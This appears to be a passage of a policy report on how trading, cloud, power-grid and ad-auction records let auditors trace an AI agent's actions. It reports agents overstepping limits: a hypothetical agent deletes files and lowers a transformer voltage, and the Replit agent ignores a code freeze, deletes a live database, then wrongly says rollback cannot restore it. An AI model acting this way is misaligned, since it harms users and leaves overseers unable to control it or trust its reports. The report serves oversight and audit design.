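Cutting the central system's costs can raise costs for others. The exchanges drafted a proposal that would have saved $70 million to $90 million a year, then shelved it because industry groups expected parts of it to raise brokers' compliance costs. The version the SEC approved in March 2026 should save $55 million to $73 million.

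In April 2026 the SEC opened a general review of CAT and asked for comments on its purpose, scope, funding, privacy and security. FINRA (2026), which is not a neutral party, replied that CAT is essential to market oversight. CNA notes that some conservatives wanted to abolish CAT.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to keep CAT and take direct control of it. According to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, a new rule, 17a-26, would replace Rule 613. Brokers and exchanges would report substantially the same information to the SEC or to an operator of its choice. Congress would provide the money, which the SEC recovers through fees on the exchanges, and the exchanges would probably pass those fees on to brokers and investors. Only authorized regulatory staff could use the data, and only for regulatory purposes.

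The proposal would not restore the names. It would require reporting firms to keep their own copies of their reports for at least three years, the same period after which CAT's operator now deletes its copy. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) gives 25 January 2027 as the deadline for comments, and the current rules apply in the meantime.

### How European rules identify the algorithm

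European rules include fields for the algorithm itself. Britain kept the EU's wording when it left, and the FCA's *Content and format of order records as referred to in Article 28*, from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, lists what a firm covered by the rule must record. Two fields matter most for agents:

- "Investment decision within firm" identifies the person or algorithm responsible for deciding to trade. A person appears under a national identity number and an algorithm under a code of up to 50 characters.
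- "Execution within firm" identifies the person or algorithm responsible for carrying out the trade. If several were involved, the firm decides which had primary responsibility and enters only that one.

A record can show that one algorithm chose the share and another executed the purchase, which is useful when the choice was sensible but the execution was poor. ESMA's *Final Report On RTS 22 on transaction data reporting under Art. 26* (2025) proposed no changes to the EU's reporting standards, so the existing definitions stay in force while ESMA considers a broader simplification.

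The fields fit agents inside a trading firm better than they fit a customer's agent. The fund is the broker's client, and its agent made the investment decision outside the broker, so the broker would leave the investment-decision field blank. The broker would record the fund's identity and could record its own execution algorithm, but not the agent that decided to buy the shares. The execution field also applies only to completed trades, so it would be blank for the cancelled 2,000 shares. If the fund used three agents, one to research companies, one to set the size of each order and one to send it, the form could not record all three.

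A February 2025 circular on retail investors from India's securities regulator, SEBI, requires algorithmic orders to carry an identifier issued by the exchange. It also requires brokers to ask the exchange before changing an approved algorithm. The identifier can distinguish a customer's software from the customer, a distinction the European investment-decision field does not make.

### From an order back to a strategy and a model

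An algorithm's code is not enough to identify a trading strategy when several algorithms act together. In its February 2026 briefing, ESMA notes that supervisors have to link abusive or disorderly trading to a particular strategy, but firms define strategies differently. Some treat trading in many instruments and markets as one strategy, while others claim to have thousands. ESMA defines a strategy as decision logic that autonomously pursues a defined trading objective through one or more algorithms, and adds that it must produce observable trading behaviour.

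Labeling each order by strategy works well for a program that only exploits price differences between two exchanges. It is harder for an agent with a broad instruction such as "grow this portfolio", which might buy on news in the morning and trade on price differences in the afternoon. The firm would have to decide whether the agent has one strategy or several, and label its orders accordingly.

ESMA is clearer about changes to a model. Firms must approve, timestamp and record every material change to an algorithm, and ESMA's examples include retraining a machine-learning component. It also warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Orders carry no version number, but an auditor could work out which version of the model placed an order by comparing its time with the firm's record of changes. This only works if the firm recorded the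 changes properly.

Many firms will rent their models from an AI company. ESMA says a firm that uses someone else's algorithm remains fully and solely responsible for complying with the rules. Its contracts should give it access to test documents and records, and the power to suspend trading without the supplier's consent. A fund's contract with an AI company would therefore need to cover updates to the model, or the fund could be answerable for a change it didn't know about. If one company's algorithm generates orders and another firm executes them, the executing firm also counts as trading algorithmically and has to meet the requirements.

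The rules still apply when a person approves each order, so long as an algorithm set the price, quantity, timing or some other parameter. But they don't apply if the algorithm only suggests a trade and a person places the order without algorithmic help. An employee could therefore follow the agent's every suggestion and leave a record that names only the employee.

ESMA also expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. It doesn't say what counts as an adequate explanation, and the agent's own account of its decisions would be weak evidence. The briefing is non-binding guidance on binding rules.

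Much of the briefing concerns prevention. Firms must set "hard blocks", which are limits on price, size and message volume that stop an order before it reaches the market. A trader can't override them alone. Although trading has such good records, it still relies heavily on pre-trade checks, which is sensible because software can buy so much in a minute.

### What the order record leaves out

An agent might cancel an order to buy 2,000 shares after eight seconds because it found a better price elsewhere. It might also have placed the order to push up the price of shares the fund already owned before selling them. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) would have the same entry for the cancelled order in both cases. Only the surrounding trades would differ, and even those might be ambiguous.

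Whether trading counts as spoofing depends on intent. In the Stevenson case, investigators could point to a repeated pattern of taking a position, placing orders, selling and cancelling. An agent could adopt the same pattern because it had proved profitable, without anybody at the fund asking for it. An auditor could find the pattern in CAT data but could not use that data to settle what the agent was trying to do or what its owners knew. For that, the auditor needs the agent-side log, including the instructions the fund gave the agent, the data it received and the version of the model it ran on, none of which CAT contains.

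CAT also omits some of what happens before an order. Exemptions keep out verbal activity on exchange floors and some electronic requests for quotes that a trader can't immediately act on. The concept release lists the treatment of both among earlier changes to CAT's requirements. In a request for a quote, a trader asks dealers what price they would offer before committing to a trade. If an agent asked five dealers for prices and used each answer to press the others for a better one, CAT might contain only the order that followed. Written messages are a separate problem, and regulators have fined firms whose staff did business on unrecorded channels.

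CAT is also limited to shares and listed options. If the agent had bought the shares and sold futures against them, an auditor with only CAT data would see the share purchase but not the futures sale.

### Scorecard for US securities trading

The scores are for a regulator auditing an agent's orders through CAT, under the rules in force in November 2026.

| Question | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
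| Duty to record | 2 | A binding rule and plan name the events to report, and regulators enforce them |
| Record holder | 2 | Brokers and exchanges write the records, and a central operator keeps them |
| Attribution | 1 | CAT leads to the broker and, through the broker, to the customer; it identifies the agent only if the agent has an account to itself |
| Coverage | 1 | Orders, changes, cancellations and trades are there, but internal approvals and attempts that the fund's software blocked are not |
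| Access and retention | 2 | Regulators have a right to the data for three years, which is enough for most cases but shorter than the limitation period |
| Resistance to alteration | 1 | Different firms hold matching records, which would expose many edits, but separate copies are weaker proof than signed entries |
| A rule to check against | 1 | Written rules exist, but some of the most important, including the ban on spoofing, turn on intent |

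Attribution would drop to 0 if people and software shared the account. In Europe, it would be 1 for an agent inside a trading firm, because the firm must enter a code for the agent.

Access to CAT depends heavily on who is asking. An investor who lost money to the fund's agent can't search it, so for her the score is 0. She would have to persuade a regulator to investigate, or obtain the broker's and the fund's records through a lawsuit.

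The fund could easily make these orders identifiable by giving the agent a separate account, since every order in CAT from that account would then be the agent's. If the fund also saved the broker's order number with the agent's instructions and model version, an investigator could go from a CAT entry to the agent's log without matching records by hand.

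## Cloud and industrial infrastructure: detailed logs held by the operator

A securities regulator can trace an agent's orders without asking the firm that ran the agent. When an agent changes a server or a piece of industrial equipment, the logs can be as detailed as trading records, but the organisation running the agent usually controls them and often decides what to record, how long to keep the logs and who may read them.

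A hypothetical company runs part of a high-voltage electricity grid. It rents servers and storage from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, and operates its substations from a control centre. One evening an engineer asks an agent to cut costs overnight. The agent deletes an idle server and a folder of files that look like duplicates, copies other files to a cheaper storage service, and lowers the voltage setting on a transformer to save energy. By morning the billing department can't find its files, and machines at two factories have shut down.

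### What each action leaves behind

Cloud providers distinguish between managing a resource and using the data inside it. Deleting a server is a management event, while deleting a single file from storage is a data event. AWS's *Logging management events* gives other examples of management events, including changing security permissions, configuring network routes and setting up logging. AWS's CloudTrail service can record both types, but by default it records only management events.

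According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*, every customer automatically gets a searchable record of the past 90 days of management events, which they can view for free. Each search covers one account and one region, and can filter by only one attribute and a time range. So an auditor could list everything the engineer's account did that night, but would have to pick out the deletions by hand.

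To keep events for longer than 90 days, the company has to create either a trail, which continuously copies events to storage, or a separate event database. A new trail still leaves out data events unless the company adds them, which costs extra.

| What the agent does | Where the action appears | On by default? | How long the record lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the server | CloudTrail management event | Yes | 90 days, or longer with a trail |
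| Deletes the files | CloudTrail data event | No, and it costs extra | As long as the company stores it |
| Copies files to another service | Network flow log, with addresses and volumes but no contents | No | As long as the company stores it |
| Lowers the voltage setting | Control system log and sensor readings | Depends on the equipment | As long as the company stores it |

With the default settings, the company could prove which account deleted the server but not which account deleted the billing files, even though the files may be worth far more. The default is understandable because recording every read and write on a busy storage service gets expensive, but a company that gives an agent access to important files should pay to log data events on at least those files.

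AWS also offers five-minute summaries of data events. These may be enough to spot a burst of deletions, but an auditor needs the individual entries to establish what happened to one file.

Unlike cloud logs, equipment readings record the physical effect of an agent's actions. If the agent reported a small voltage change and the sensors measured a large one, the auditor would know that the report was wrong or that something else had happened on the grid. The readings don't identify who changed the setting. The auditor needs the control system's log for that, and some industrial equipment has no built-in logging.

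### What US federal agencies must keep

The US government's logging rules for its own systems are among the most detailed. After the SolarWinds intrusion, in which hackers entered government networks through a software update, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-21-31, *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021). It required agencies to keep most kinds of log for 12 months in active storage and another 18 months in cheaper "cold" storage. Agencies had to keep complete copies of network traffic, which are enormous, for only 72 hours. Log entries had to include an accurate time, a device identifier, network addresses and, where appropriate, the username and the command executed.

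Few agencies complied by the August 2023 deadline. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked 23 of them at that point (*Cybersecurity*, 2023). Three had reached the required tier, three were at the basic tier, and 17 were at tier 0, which the memorandum calls "not effective". Agencies blamed a lack of staff and technical difficulties with logging, among other problems. An agency could have some logs and still be at tier 0, because a single component that missed the most important requirements put the whole agency there. Still, all 19 of GAO's recommendations on logging remained open in May 2026.

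On 22 May 2026 the budget office rescinded M-21-31 and replaced it with M-26-14. Vought (2026) argues in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* that keeping vast quantities of logs without a clear use had proved neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. M-26-14 requires agencies to keep logs searchable for at least six months and retrievable for at least a year.

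The memorandum is inconsistent about how long logs must stay searchable. Its logging maturity scale requires only three months at the "Advanced" level, which agencies must reach. The six-month requirement appears at the level above.

The deadlines run from the publication of a technical guide by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the government's civilian cyber-defence agency. *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026) dates the guide to 20 August 2026, which makes the Advanced level due by 6 July 2027.

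The new rules are broad in some respects. They cover industrial equipment and systems that contractors run for an agency. They also require logs that record which account performed an operation, which items it accessed, changed or destroyed, and which infrastructure it added or removed. These requirements would help to reconstruct what an agent did during overnight maintenance.

Outside investigators can now get logs in fewer cases. Under M-21-31, agencies had to give relevant logs to CISA and the FBI on request. M-26-14 limits that duty to cases of "known or suspected compromise" of a federal network. The duty may not apply when an agent deletes the wrong database by mistake, because no intruder has compromised the network.

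Shorter retention is reasonable because most agencies failed to meet the earlier rule, and a year of usable logs is better than an unmet requirement to keep 30 months of them. But it removes old evidence, as the recent cuts to the Consolidated Audit Trail did in securities trading.

### What the North American grid rules require

The hypothetical grid company isn't a federal agency, so M-26-14 doesn't apply to it. Its duties come from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves those standards.

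NERC's current standard on event logs, *CIP-007-6*, requires companies to log successful logins, failed logins and access attempts, and detected malicious software, as far as the equipment allows. One stated purpose is "after-the-fact investigations". Where technically feasible, companies must keep these logs for 90 days for the systems with the highest potential impact on the grid and for medium-impact systems at control centres. Low-impact systems are exempt.

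The list doesn't include commands. A log that met only the CIP-007-6 minimum would show that the engineer's account logged in to the control system at 2 a.m., but it could omit the command that lowered the transformer's voltage setting and shut down the factories. Another NERC standard, CIP-010, covers changes to a system's configuration, and many control systems record operating commands anyway.

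For high-impact systems, the company must review a summary or sample of the logged events at least every 15 days, which goes further than most logging rules. However, a sample may not include the entry that matters.

FERC approved revised versions of 11 of these standards on 19 March 2026 (*Virtualization Reliability Standards*, 2026), and NERC's *Errata and Supplemental Petition for Approval* lists CIP-007-6 among the versions to retire. Sources disagree about when the changes take effect. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives 1 April 2028, but also says they take effect on the first day of the first quarter at least 24 months after 26 May 2026, which would be 1 July 2028. The security company Dragos gives the July date.

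A second standard, NERC's *CIP-015-1*, requires companies to monitor traffic inside their protected networks and to detect and evaluate anomalies. They must also protect the data against unauthorized deletion or modification. But they have to keep only the data connected with an anomaly, and only until they have dealt with it. If the agent changed the voltage through a connection it used every night, the monitoring system might find nothing unusual and the company could discard the data.

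CIP-015-1 is a rule for real-time monitoring, and it produces an audit trail only for activity that someone has already flagged. For three calendar years, the company must keep evidence that it has the required processes, so an auditor could find proof of a monitoring system long after the records of the traffic it monitored are gone.

FERC approved CIP-015-1 in June 2025, but it does not become enforceable until 1 October 2028, starting with control centres, according to Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* (2026). FERC approved a broader version, CIP-015-2, on 10 August 2026, and it will replace the first in stages between October 2029 and October 2031. Dragos found adequate network monitoring in only 46 per cent of the industrial environments it assessed. It sells such monitoring, and its customers may not be typical, but the long timetable also suggests that many companies need to improve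 their monitoring.

### When the log names the wrong actor

If the agent used the engineer's access key, CloudTrail would correctly record that the engineer's account deleted the server, and a manager reading the entry would probably conclude that the engineer did it. Li and colleagues point out that agents can misunderstand a request, or extend a task beyond what the user meant, and then delete data or change records with the user's effective privileges. In the log, these actions would look like the user's decisions.

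An intruder could also be responsible. *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's incident-response business Mandiant, describes attackers who steal long-lived login tokens and keys from software suppliers and use them to enter the systems of the suppliers' customers (Kutscher, 2026). If an engineer, an agent and an intruder can all use the same key, a deletion produces the same log entry whichever of them made it.

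Shared service accounts cause similar trouble. Companies often create one account for all their maintenance scripts, and they can easily add an agent to it. The log then shows that "maintenance" deleted the files, and an auditor has to work out which of a dozen programs was running. M-26-14's requirement to determine "the identity used" doesn't solve this, because recording the shared account satisfies it.

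The standard remedy is to give each agent its own identity, with only the permissions its work requires. Every entry under that identity then records something the agent did, and the company can withdraw the agent's access without locking out the engineer. The entry still doesn't show who set the task. AWS lets a program take on a temporary role under a session name, which CloudTrail records. The company could use a task number as the session name and keep a separate record of who requested each task.

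Separate identities take effort to maintain, particularly when one agent starts several others. If they all inherit its identity, the auditor can't tell which agent took an action, just as with a shared account. But maintaining separate identities is a much smaller job than building a consolidated database of every order in the stock market, and one company can do it alone.

### When the agent can delete the log

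An agent with administrator rights can usually change what a system records, just as a human administrator can. It might destroy evidence without meaning to hide anything. For example, an agent told to cut storage costs might delete old logs because they take up a lot of space and nobody has opened them for months.

AWS says its default event history is immutable and unaffected by changes to a customer's trails. If the agent deleted the company's trail, the 90-day history of management events would remain, and it should include the deletion. Older events and all data events would be lost if the agent also deleted the trail's stored files and the company had no other copy.

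Hash chains and signatures can expose tampering, but they can't restore lost entries. To recover those, the company needs a second copy of the logs, which it could keep in a separate account where the agent's identity can add entries but can't change or delete them. That account's administrators should use credentials the agent doesn't have.

Although M-21-31 is no longer in force, it remains a good list of precautions. Young told agencies to restrict log access to people who need it for their jobs, copy logs promptly to a central server or write-once media, and check them periodically for changes. The system also had to alert somebody in near real time if logging stopped unexpectedly. Prompt alerts help because a gap in a log is much easier to explain soon after it starts than months later. CIP-007-6 has a similar alert rule for failures of event logging.

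Its replacement leaves more of the detail to CISA. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) reports that the new guide distinguishes logs that must be searchable, logs that must be retrievable and logs that must be kept in unalterable storage as evidence. CISA warns that a complete log can still be useless if it arrives too late, has unreliable timestamps or has been reduced to a summary. It also advises agencies to treat an AI system's interpretation of a log as derived data and to keep the original entries so a person can check the result.

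### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 a coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. Lemkin had spent more than a week building an application with the agent, which was made by Replit. Replit also hosts the software its customers make. Lemkin described the episode on social media as it unfolded, saying he had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent ran database commands anyway and wiped records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

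When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent admitted that it had broken his instructions and said it had panicked after seeing empty results. It also told him that a rollback could not restore the database, but the rollback worked when he tried it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted the application's live data while working in development, and called this unacceptable. Replit began separating customers' development databases from their live ones, and Masad promised a mode in which the agent could plan and discuss changes without making them.

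Most of the public evidence is Lemkin's posts, his screenshots of the conversation and Masad's statement. Masad's confirmation and the missing data show that the deletion happened. But an engineer can't tell from "panicked" whether the freeze had dropped out of the model's context, the model had misread a query or it had ignored the instruction. An outside auditor would need the tool-call log, including the results the agent saw before it ran the command.

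If Lemkin had believed the agent's statement about the rollback, he might have abandoned data that he could recover in minutes. After an incident like this, the operator should check the backups directly before asking the agent about them.

Lemkin noticed the loss quickly because he was working with the agent at the time. An agent running alone overnight could have kept writing to the empty database until morning. The recoverable share was high because a backup existed and the agent hadn't damaged it, but an agent with broad enough rights could delete the backups too. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now delete backups from cloud storage so that their victims can't recover. He recommends keeping backups in unalterable storage, outside the company's main login system, which would also protect them from a careless agent.

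Separating the two databases corrected a system factor, so the repair protects Replit's other customers too.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

There are no good public figures on how long organisations take to notice an agent's mistakes. Hacker intrusions offer a rough comparison, because they also leave traces in logs that often nobody reads. The usual measure is dwell time, the number of days between an intruder's entry and the day the intruder is discovered.

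In Mandiant's investigations during 2025, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for cases involving espionage or North Koreans who obtained IT jobs under false identities. Mandiant (2026) attributes much of the overall rise to intruders who hid in devices at the edge of a network, such as routers, which often lack the standard monitoring tools.

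Organisations found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52 per cent of cases, up from 43 per cent in 2024, and learned of it from an outsider in the rest. According to a summary of the report on longform.social, intruders went undetected for a median of nine days when the organisation found them itself and 25 days when an outsider told it. The organisation's own systems may well have recorded signs of the intrusion during those 25 days without anyone recognising them.

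Kutscher also describes malicious software called BRICKSTORM that stayed in some networks for nearly 400 days. He warns that a company that keeps its logs for only 90 days can't find out how such an intruder got in. Comparing the retention periods with these delays shows how often the first entries would be gone:

| Record | Kept for | First day still there after 122 days? | After nearly 400 days? |
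|---|---|---|---|
| AWS event history | 90 days | No | No |
| Grid logs under CIP-007-6 | At least 90 days | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Federal logs under M-26-14 | At least one year | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Federal logs under the rescinded M-21-31 | 30 months for most logs | Yes | Yes |

The comparison with agents is imperfect. Mandiant sees the cases clients bring to it, which are probably more serious than average. Intruders also try to hide, whereas an agent that breaks a billing system will usually cause complaints the next day. But an agent's less obvious mistakes could go unnoticed for longer than an intrusion. If the agent had made the billing files readable by anyone on the internet, the log would show only an authorized account making permitted changes, and a security team looking for intruders would have little reason to investigate.

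If nobody reads an organisation's logs, keeping them longer helps to explain a harm but does little to end it sooner. Having someone spend an hour each morning reviewing what the agent deleted and which permissions it changed might prevent more damage than storing the logs for another year. The log of management events suits this review because it is much shorter than a log of every file access.

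### Scorecard for cloud and industrial infrastructure

The cloud scores are for a customer who lost data when a private company's agent changed the company's AWS account, which used the default logging settings. The grid scores are for a NERC auditor at a US control centre that meets only the minimum requirements of CIP-007-6. In both cases, the agent uses an employee's login.

| Question | Cloud | Grid | Reason |
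|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to record | 0 | 2 | No general rule makes an ordinary company keep cloud logs; NERC's standard names the events to log, and NERC enforces it |
| Record holder | 1 | 1 | AWS writes and stores the cloud log, but the company controls who reads it; the grid company keeps its own logs |
| Attribution | 0 | 0 | The logs show an account that a person and an agent share |
| Coverage | 0 | 0 | The cloud log leaves out access to files, and the grid log may leave out commands |
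| Access and retention | 1 | 1 | The customer needs consent or a court order; the NERC auditor can demand logs, but they may last only 90 days |
| Resistance to alteration | 1 | 0 | The company can't edit AWS's event history; CIP-007-6 doesn't require logs that reveal tampering |
| A rule to check against | 1 | 1 | Written rules exist, but whether a deletion or a new setting was justified usually turns on judgement |

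These scores are for the minimum, and a careful operator can do much better. Giving the agent its own identity would raise attribution to at least 1 in both columns. Switching on data events would raise the cloud's coverage score to at least 1, and logging every command would do the same for the grid's.

A federal agency would score 2 for the duty to record, since M-26-14 names the activities the agency's logs must support. Its access score depends on the incident. CISA investigators could demand the logs after a suspected break-in, but after an agent's mistake they might need the agency's permission.

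## Ad auctions: many records that are hard to join

When someone opens a web page, software often auctions the advertising space before the page finishes loading. Several companies log each auction, but they discard much of the data. Unlike the firms that report to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), they don't have to send their logs to one place or label them so that an auditor can join them.

In a hypothetical case, a shoe company lets an agent run its online advertising. One evening the agent raises its maximum bid for ad space on sports pages, and nobody reviews the change. A minute later, a reader opens an article about a marathon on a newspaper's website.

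### From page load to advertisement

The newspaper's ad server is the software that decides which ad fills each space on the page. To fill a space, code on the page asks several ad exchanges for offers at once, a practice called header bidding. Much of this code comes from Prebid, an open-source project. Each exchange then sends a bid request describing the page, the space, the device and sometimes the reader. The requests go to demand-side platforms, which bid on behalf of advertisers.

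The shoe company's platform has roughly a tenth of a second to answer, which is too little time for a language model to consider each bid. The agent therefore sets budgets, audiences and price limits in advance, and the platform's faster software bids within them. To explain one purchase, an auditor needs both the agent's change to the limit and the platform's bid.

Suppose the platform bids $4 per thousand impressions and two rivals bid $3.50 and $2.50. An impression is one display of one ad, so the platform is offering 0.4 cents for this one. The exchange passes its highest bid to the ad server, which compares it with other exchanges' offers and with ads the newspaper has sold directly. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. AdX, Google's exchange, charges publishers 20 per cent, according to The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor,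 US judge finds*. At that rate, the newspaper would receive $3.20 per thousand impressions. The shoe company would owe its platform a separate fee.

| Step | Who records it | Who else may see the record |
|---|---|---|
| Page load | The publisher's ad server | The company that supplies the ad server |
| Bid request | The exchange and each platform that receives it | Publishers and advertisers, if their contracts allow |
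| Bids | Each platform logs its own; the exchange receives them all | An advertiser may get its own bids, but not its rivals' |
| Winner | The exchange and the ad server | The publisher, and the winning platform |
| Price | The exchange and the platform | The advertiser sees what it paid and the publisher what it received, but often neither sees both |
| Display | The ad server and any measurement company | Whoever pays for the measurement |

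Log-level data has one row for every bid or impression. Most advertisers work from a dashboard of totals instead, which might show the shoe company that it bought 200,000 impressions on 3,000 websites. The company would need the rows to find out that a tenth of its money went to one website for ads at the bottom of empty pages.

Joining the rows is difficult because each company gives the same impression its own identifier. OpenRTB, the industry's common format for bid requests, has a field for a transaction ID that every participant could share. But in 2025 Prebid changed its software so that exchanges receive different IDs for the same impression unless the publisher chooses otherwise. Publishers had a reason to want this, since a buyer who recognises the same impression on five exchanges can buy it on the cheapest one. Without a shared ID, the auditor has to match rows by time, page, size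 and price, and the match may fail if one log rounds the time.

Storage is the other obstacle. Google estimated in court filings that the technology behind its exchange handles 55 million requests a second, according to Boston 25 News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business*. At that rate, it would handle as many requests in about 32 days as CAT recorded events in all of 2024. Most auctions involve a fraction of a cent, so companies have little reason to keep the losing bids.

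### What the advertisers' audits found

ISBA, the British advertisers' association, hired the accounting firm PwC to trace how much of its members' ad spending reached publishers. The first study, published in 2020, involved 15 advertisers, 12 publishers, and the platforms and exchanges between them. PwC needed permission from companies all along the chain, and negotiating access took months. The logs then arrived in different formats. Of 267 million impressions, PwC could match only 31 million, about 12 per cent, from advertiser to publisher. Publishers received about half of what advertisers spent on the matched impressions, and PwC could not account for 15 per cent of that spending.

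When ISBA and PwC repeated the exercise in 2023, the unexplained share was 3 per cent. Digiday's *CTV ad costs rose nearly 20% in Q3 after adjusting for quality* attributes the drop to better access to log-level data. If that is right, problems with the records explain much of the missing money in 2020 better than theft does. But both studies covered large advertisers and publishers that had agreed to take part, and a dishonest intermediary is more likely to turn up elsewhere.

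A 2023 study by the US Association of National Advertisers (ANA) followed $123 million of spending by 21 advertisers and found that 36 per cent of it reached impressions that met the ANA's quality tests. An impression passes if it is measurable, appears where a person could see it, shows no sign of fraud, and is not on a "made-for-advertising" site, one that exists mainly to carry ads.

The ANA now repeats the exercise every quarter. ANA (2026) reported that the share rose from 43.3 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 to a record 45.1 per cent in the second. In the third quarter it fell to 43.1 per cent. That edition, which Digiday summarises, covers 102 marketers, $175.5 million and 23.1 billion impressions.

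| Where $100 of advertising money went, third quarter of 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Transaction costs, such as platform and exchange fees | $28.50 |
| Impressions that nobody could measure | $19.10 |
| Impressions out of view | $8.90 |
| Made-for-advertising sites | $0.40 |
| Invalid traffic, such as views by bots | $0.10 |
| Impressions that passed every test | $43.10 |

The amounts add up to slightly more than $100 because of rounding, and they exclude agency and ad-serving fees. The $19.10 is the hardest figure for an auditor to interpret, because those ads may have been good. The problem is worst in connected television, where advertisers could not measure 24 per cent of their spending, up from 16.9 per cent a quarter earlier. Measuring more ads may not help, because in the ANA's own analysis of television ads, viewability on identical supply ranged from 0 to 100 per cent depending on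 how companies had set up the measurement.

Access to the logs is also still a problem. Digiday's *$26.8 billion still wasted in programmatic despite MFA crackdown* reports that only 21 of the ANA's 39 participants had full log-level data in the second quarter of 2025. All 39 companies had volunteered for a study of their own logs, so the share among ordinary advertisers is probably lower.

Made-for-advertising sites took 15 per cent of the money in the ANA's study in 2023 and 0.4 per cent three years later, which is good evidence that a late audit can change behaviour. Once advertisers knew which sites these were, they could stop buying from them. However, the study's participants are unusually attentive, and the remaining junk may have changed form. The *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* for early 2026 warns of "AI slop" as a growing type of such content. Audits have done less about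 fees, which rose from 23.7 per cent of spending at the end of 2025 to 28.5 per cent, perhaps because an advertiser can block a website more easily than it can do without its buying platform.

Advertisers who find waste after the fact usually don't get their money back. Google does credit them for invalid traffic, and Digiday's *Google's antitrust troubles aren't over* notes that it is starting to tell them exactly how much, but invalid traffic is the smallest item in the table.

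### How hidden auction rules came to light

An advertiser with perfect logs of its own bids may still not know how the exchange chose the winner. Two sets of lawsuits against Google show how long that information can stay hidden.

Texas and other states filed the first lawsuit against Google on 16 December 2020, according to The Texas Lawbook. The states described an internal programme called Project Bernanke, which began in 2013. They said Google's tool for advertisers used data from past auctions to adjust the bids it sent to Google's own exchange, without publishers' knowledge. Outsiders learned of the programme by name in 2021, about eight years after it began, because Google accidentally filed a court document without redacting it properly. Google disputes the states' account of what the programme did.

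The states also described a programme that varied the exchange's fee from one auction to the next while keeping the average near 20 per cent. A publisher that checked its average fee would have found nothing wrong. To detect the variation, it would have needed the fee and the competing bids for each impression.

The US Justice Department and a group of states brought the second case in January 2023. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges. Three of the practices in dispute affected how auctions ran:

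- First Look gave AdX the chance to buy an impression before other exchanges could compete for it.
- Last Look let AdX see the best rival offer before making its own.
- Unified Pricing Rules stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for other exchanges.

Google had stopped using the first two by the time of the ruling. The pricing rules were never secret, since Google announced them in 2019 and publishers had to follow them. The lawsuit added evidence of their purpose and cost. National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* reports that the plaintiffs' own expert expected AdX's fee to fall from 20 per cent to about 16.6 per cent without them.

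Compensation is slower still. In July 2025, a Texas judge postponed the states' trial until the federal case has a final judgment (Berg, 2025, *Google Gets AGs' Ad Tech Trial Delayed In Texas*). The states want more than $100 billion in penalties. The newspaper publishers Gannett and the Daily Mail must wait until October 2027 for their own trial (Koenig, 2026, *Google Gets Gannett, Daily Mail Ad Tech Trial Delayed*). If they win, they will recover money for auctions whose bid records may no longer exist.

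Amazon faces similar claims. In the week of Brinkema's September 2026 ruling on remedies, the Federal Trade Commission sued the company, alleging that it had secretly inflated prices in its search-ad auctions. Amazon strongly disagrees, according to Marketing Brew's *Google won’t have to sell off ad exchange in ad-tech monopoly case*.

### What Google will have to disclose

On 2 September 2026, Judge Brinkema declined to make Google sell AdX or publish its auction code. *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European Commission, by contrast, holds that only divesting part of Google's services would fix the same conduct.

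The judge's remedies would still produce much better records. Publishers will be able to get AdX's bid data, including losing bids. For each ad served, Google must supply a data file with the candidate prices, any adjustments and the reason the winning ad was chosen. This file would have made Bernanke and the varying fee much harder to hide. A court-appointed monitor will also have access to Google's documents, staff and source code for six years. The Justice Department had warned that Google could manipulate its algorithms in ways "too difficult to detect". A monitor who can read the code has a better chance of catching such manipulation than an auditor who has only logs.

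None of this is in force. The two sides filed a joint draft of the final judgment on 2 October 2026, with their competing wording in brackets. AdExchanger's *Google And The DOJ Filed Their Proposed Final Judgments* sets out the disagreements:

| Issue | Justice Department | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for connecting AdX to Prebid | 6 months | 12 months |
| Start outside the United States | At once | Up to 24 months later |
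| When a publisher may request its ad server data | While considering a rival server | After deciding to switch |
| Who proposes candidates for monitor | The government | Google |
| What Google owes the monitor | "Full and complete access" | "Reasonable assistance" |

In mid-November the parties were still working through the judgment, which takes effect 60 days after the judge signs it. Google intends to appeal.

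*DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the judgment covers only display ads on the open web, not search ads, social media, mobile apps or streaming television. It also excludes DV360, Google's buying platform for large advertisers, which *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies* (Montoya, 2026) counts among the government's losses. The bid data goes to publishers, so the shoe company would have to ask the newspaper for it.

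Prebid has proposed that ad servers bid into its auction, reversing the present order. This may create a more independent record, because Google's bids would arrive alongside everyone else's in software that the publisher or its supplier runs, and the publisher wouldn't have to rely on Google's file alone. AdExchanger's *Prebid’s Proposed Auction Overhaul Would Do What The Court Wouldn’t* reports that the working group hopes to finish the design by the end of the first quarter. Prebid can't force Google to connect in this way.

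### Can a bidder check the result without seeing rival bids?

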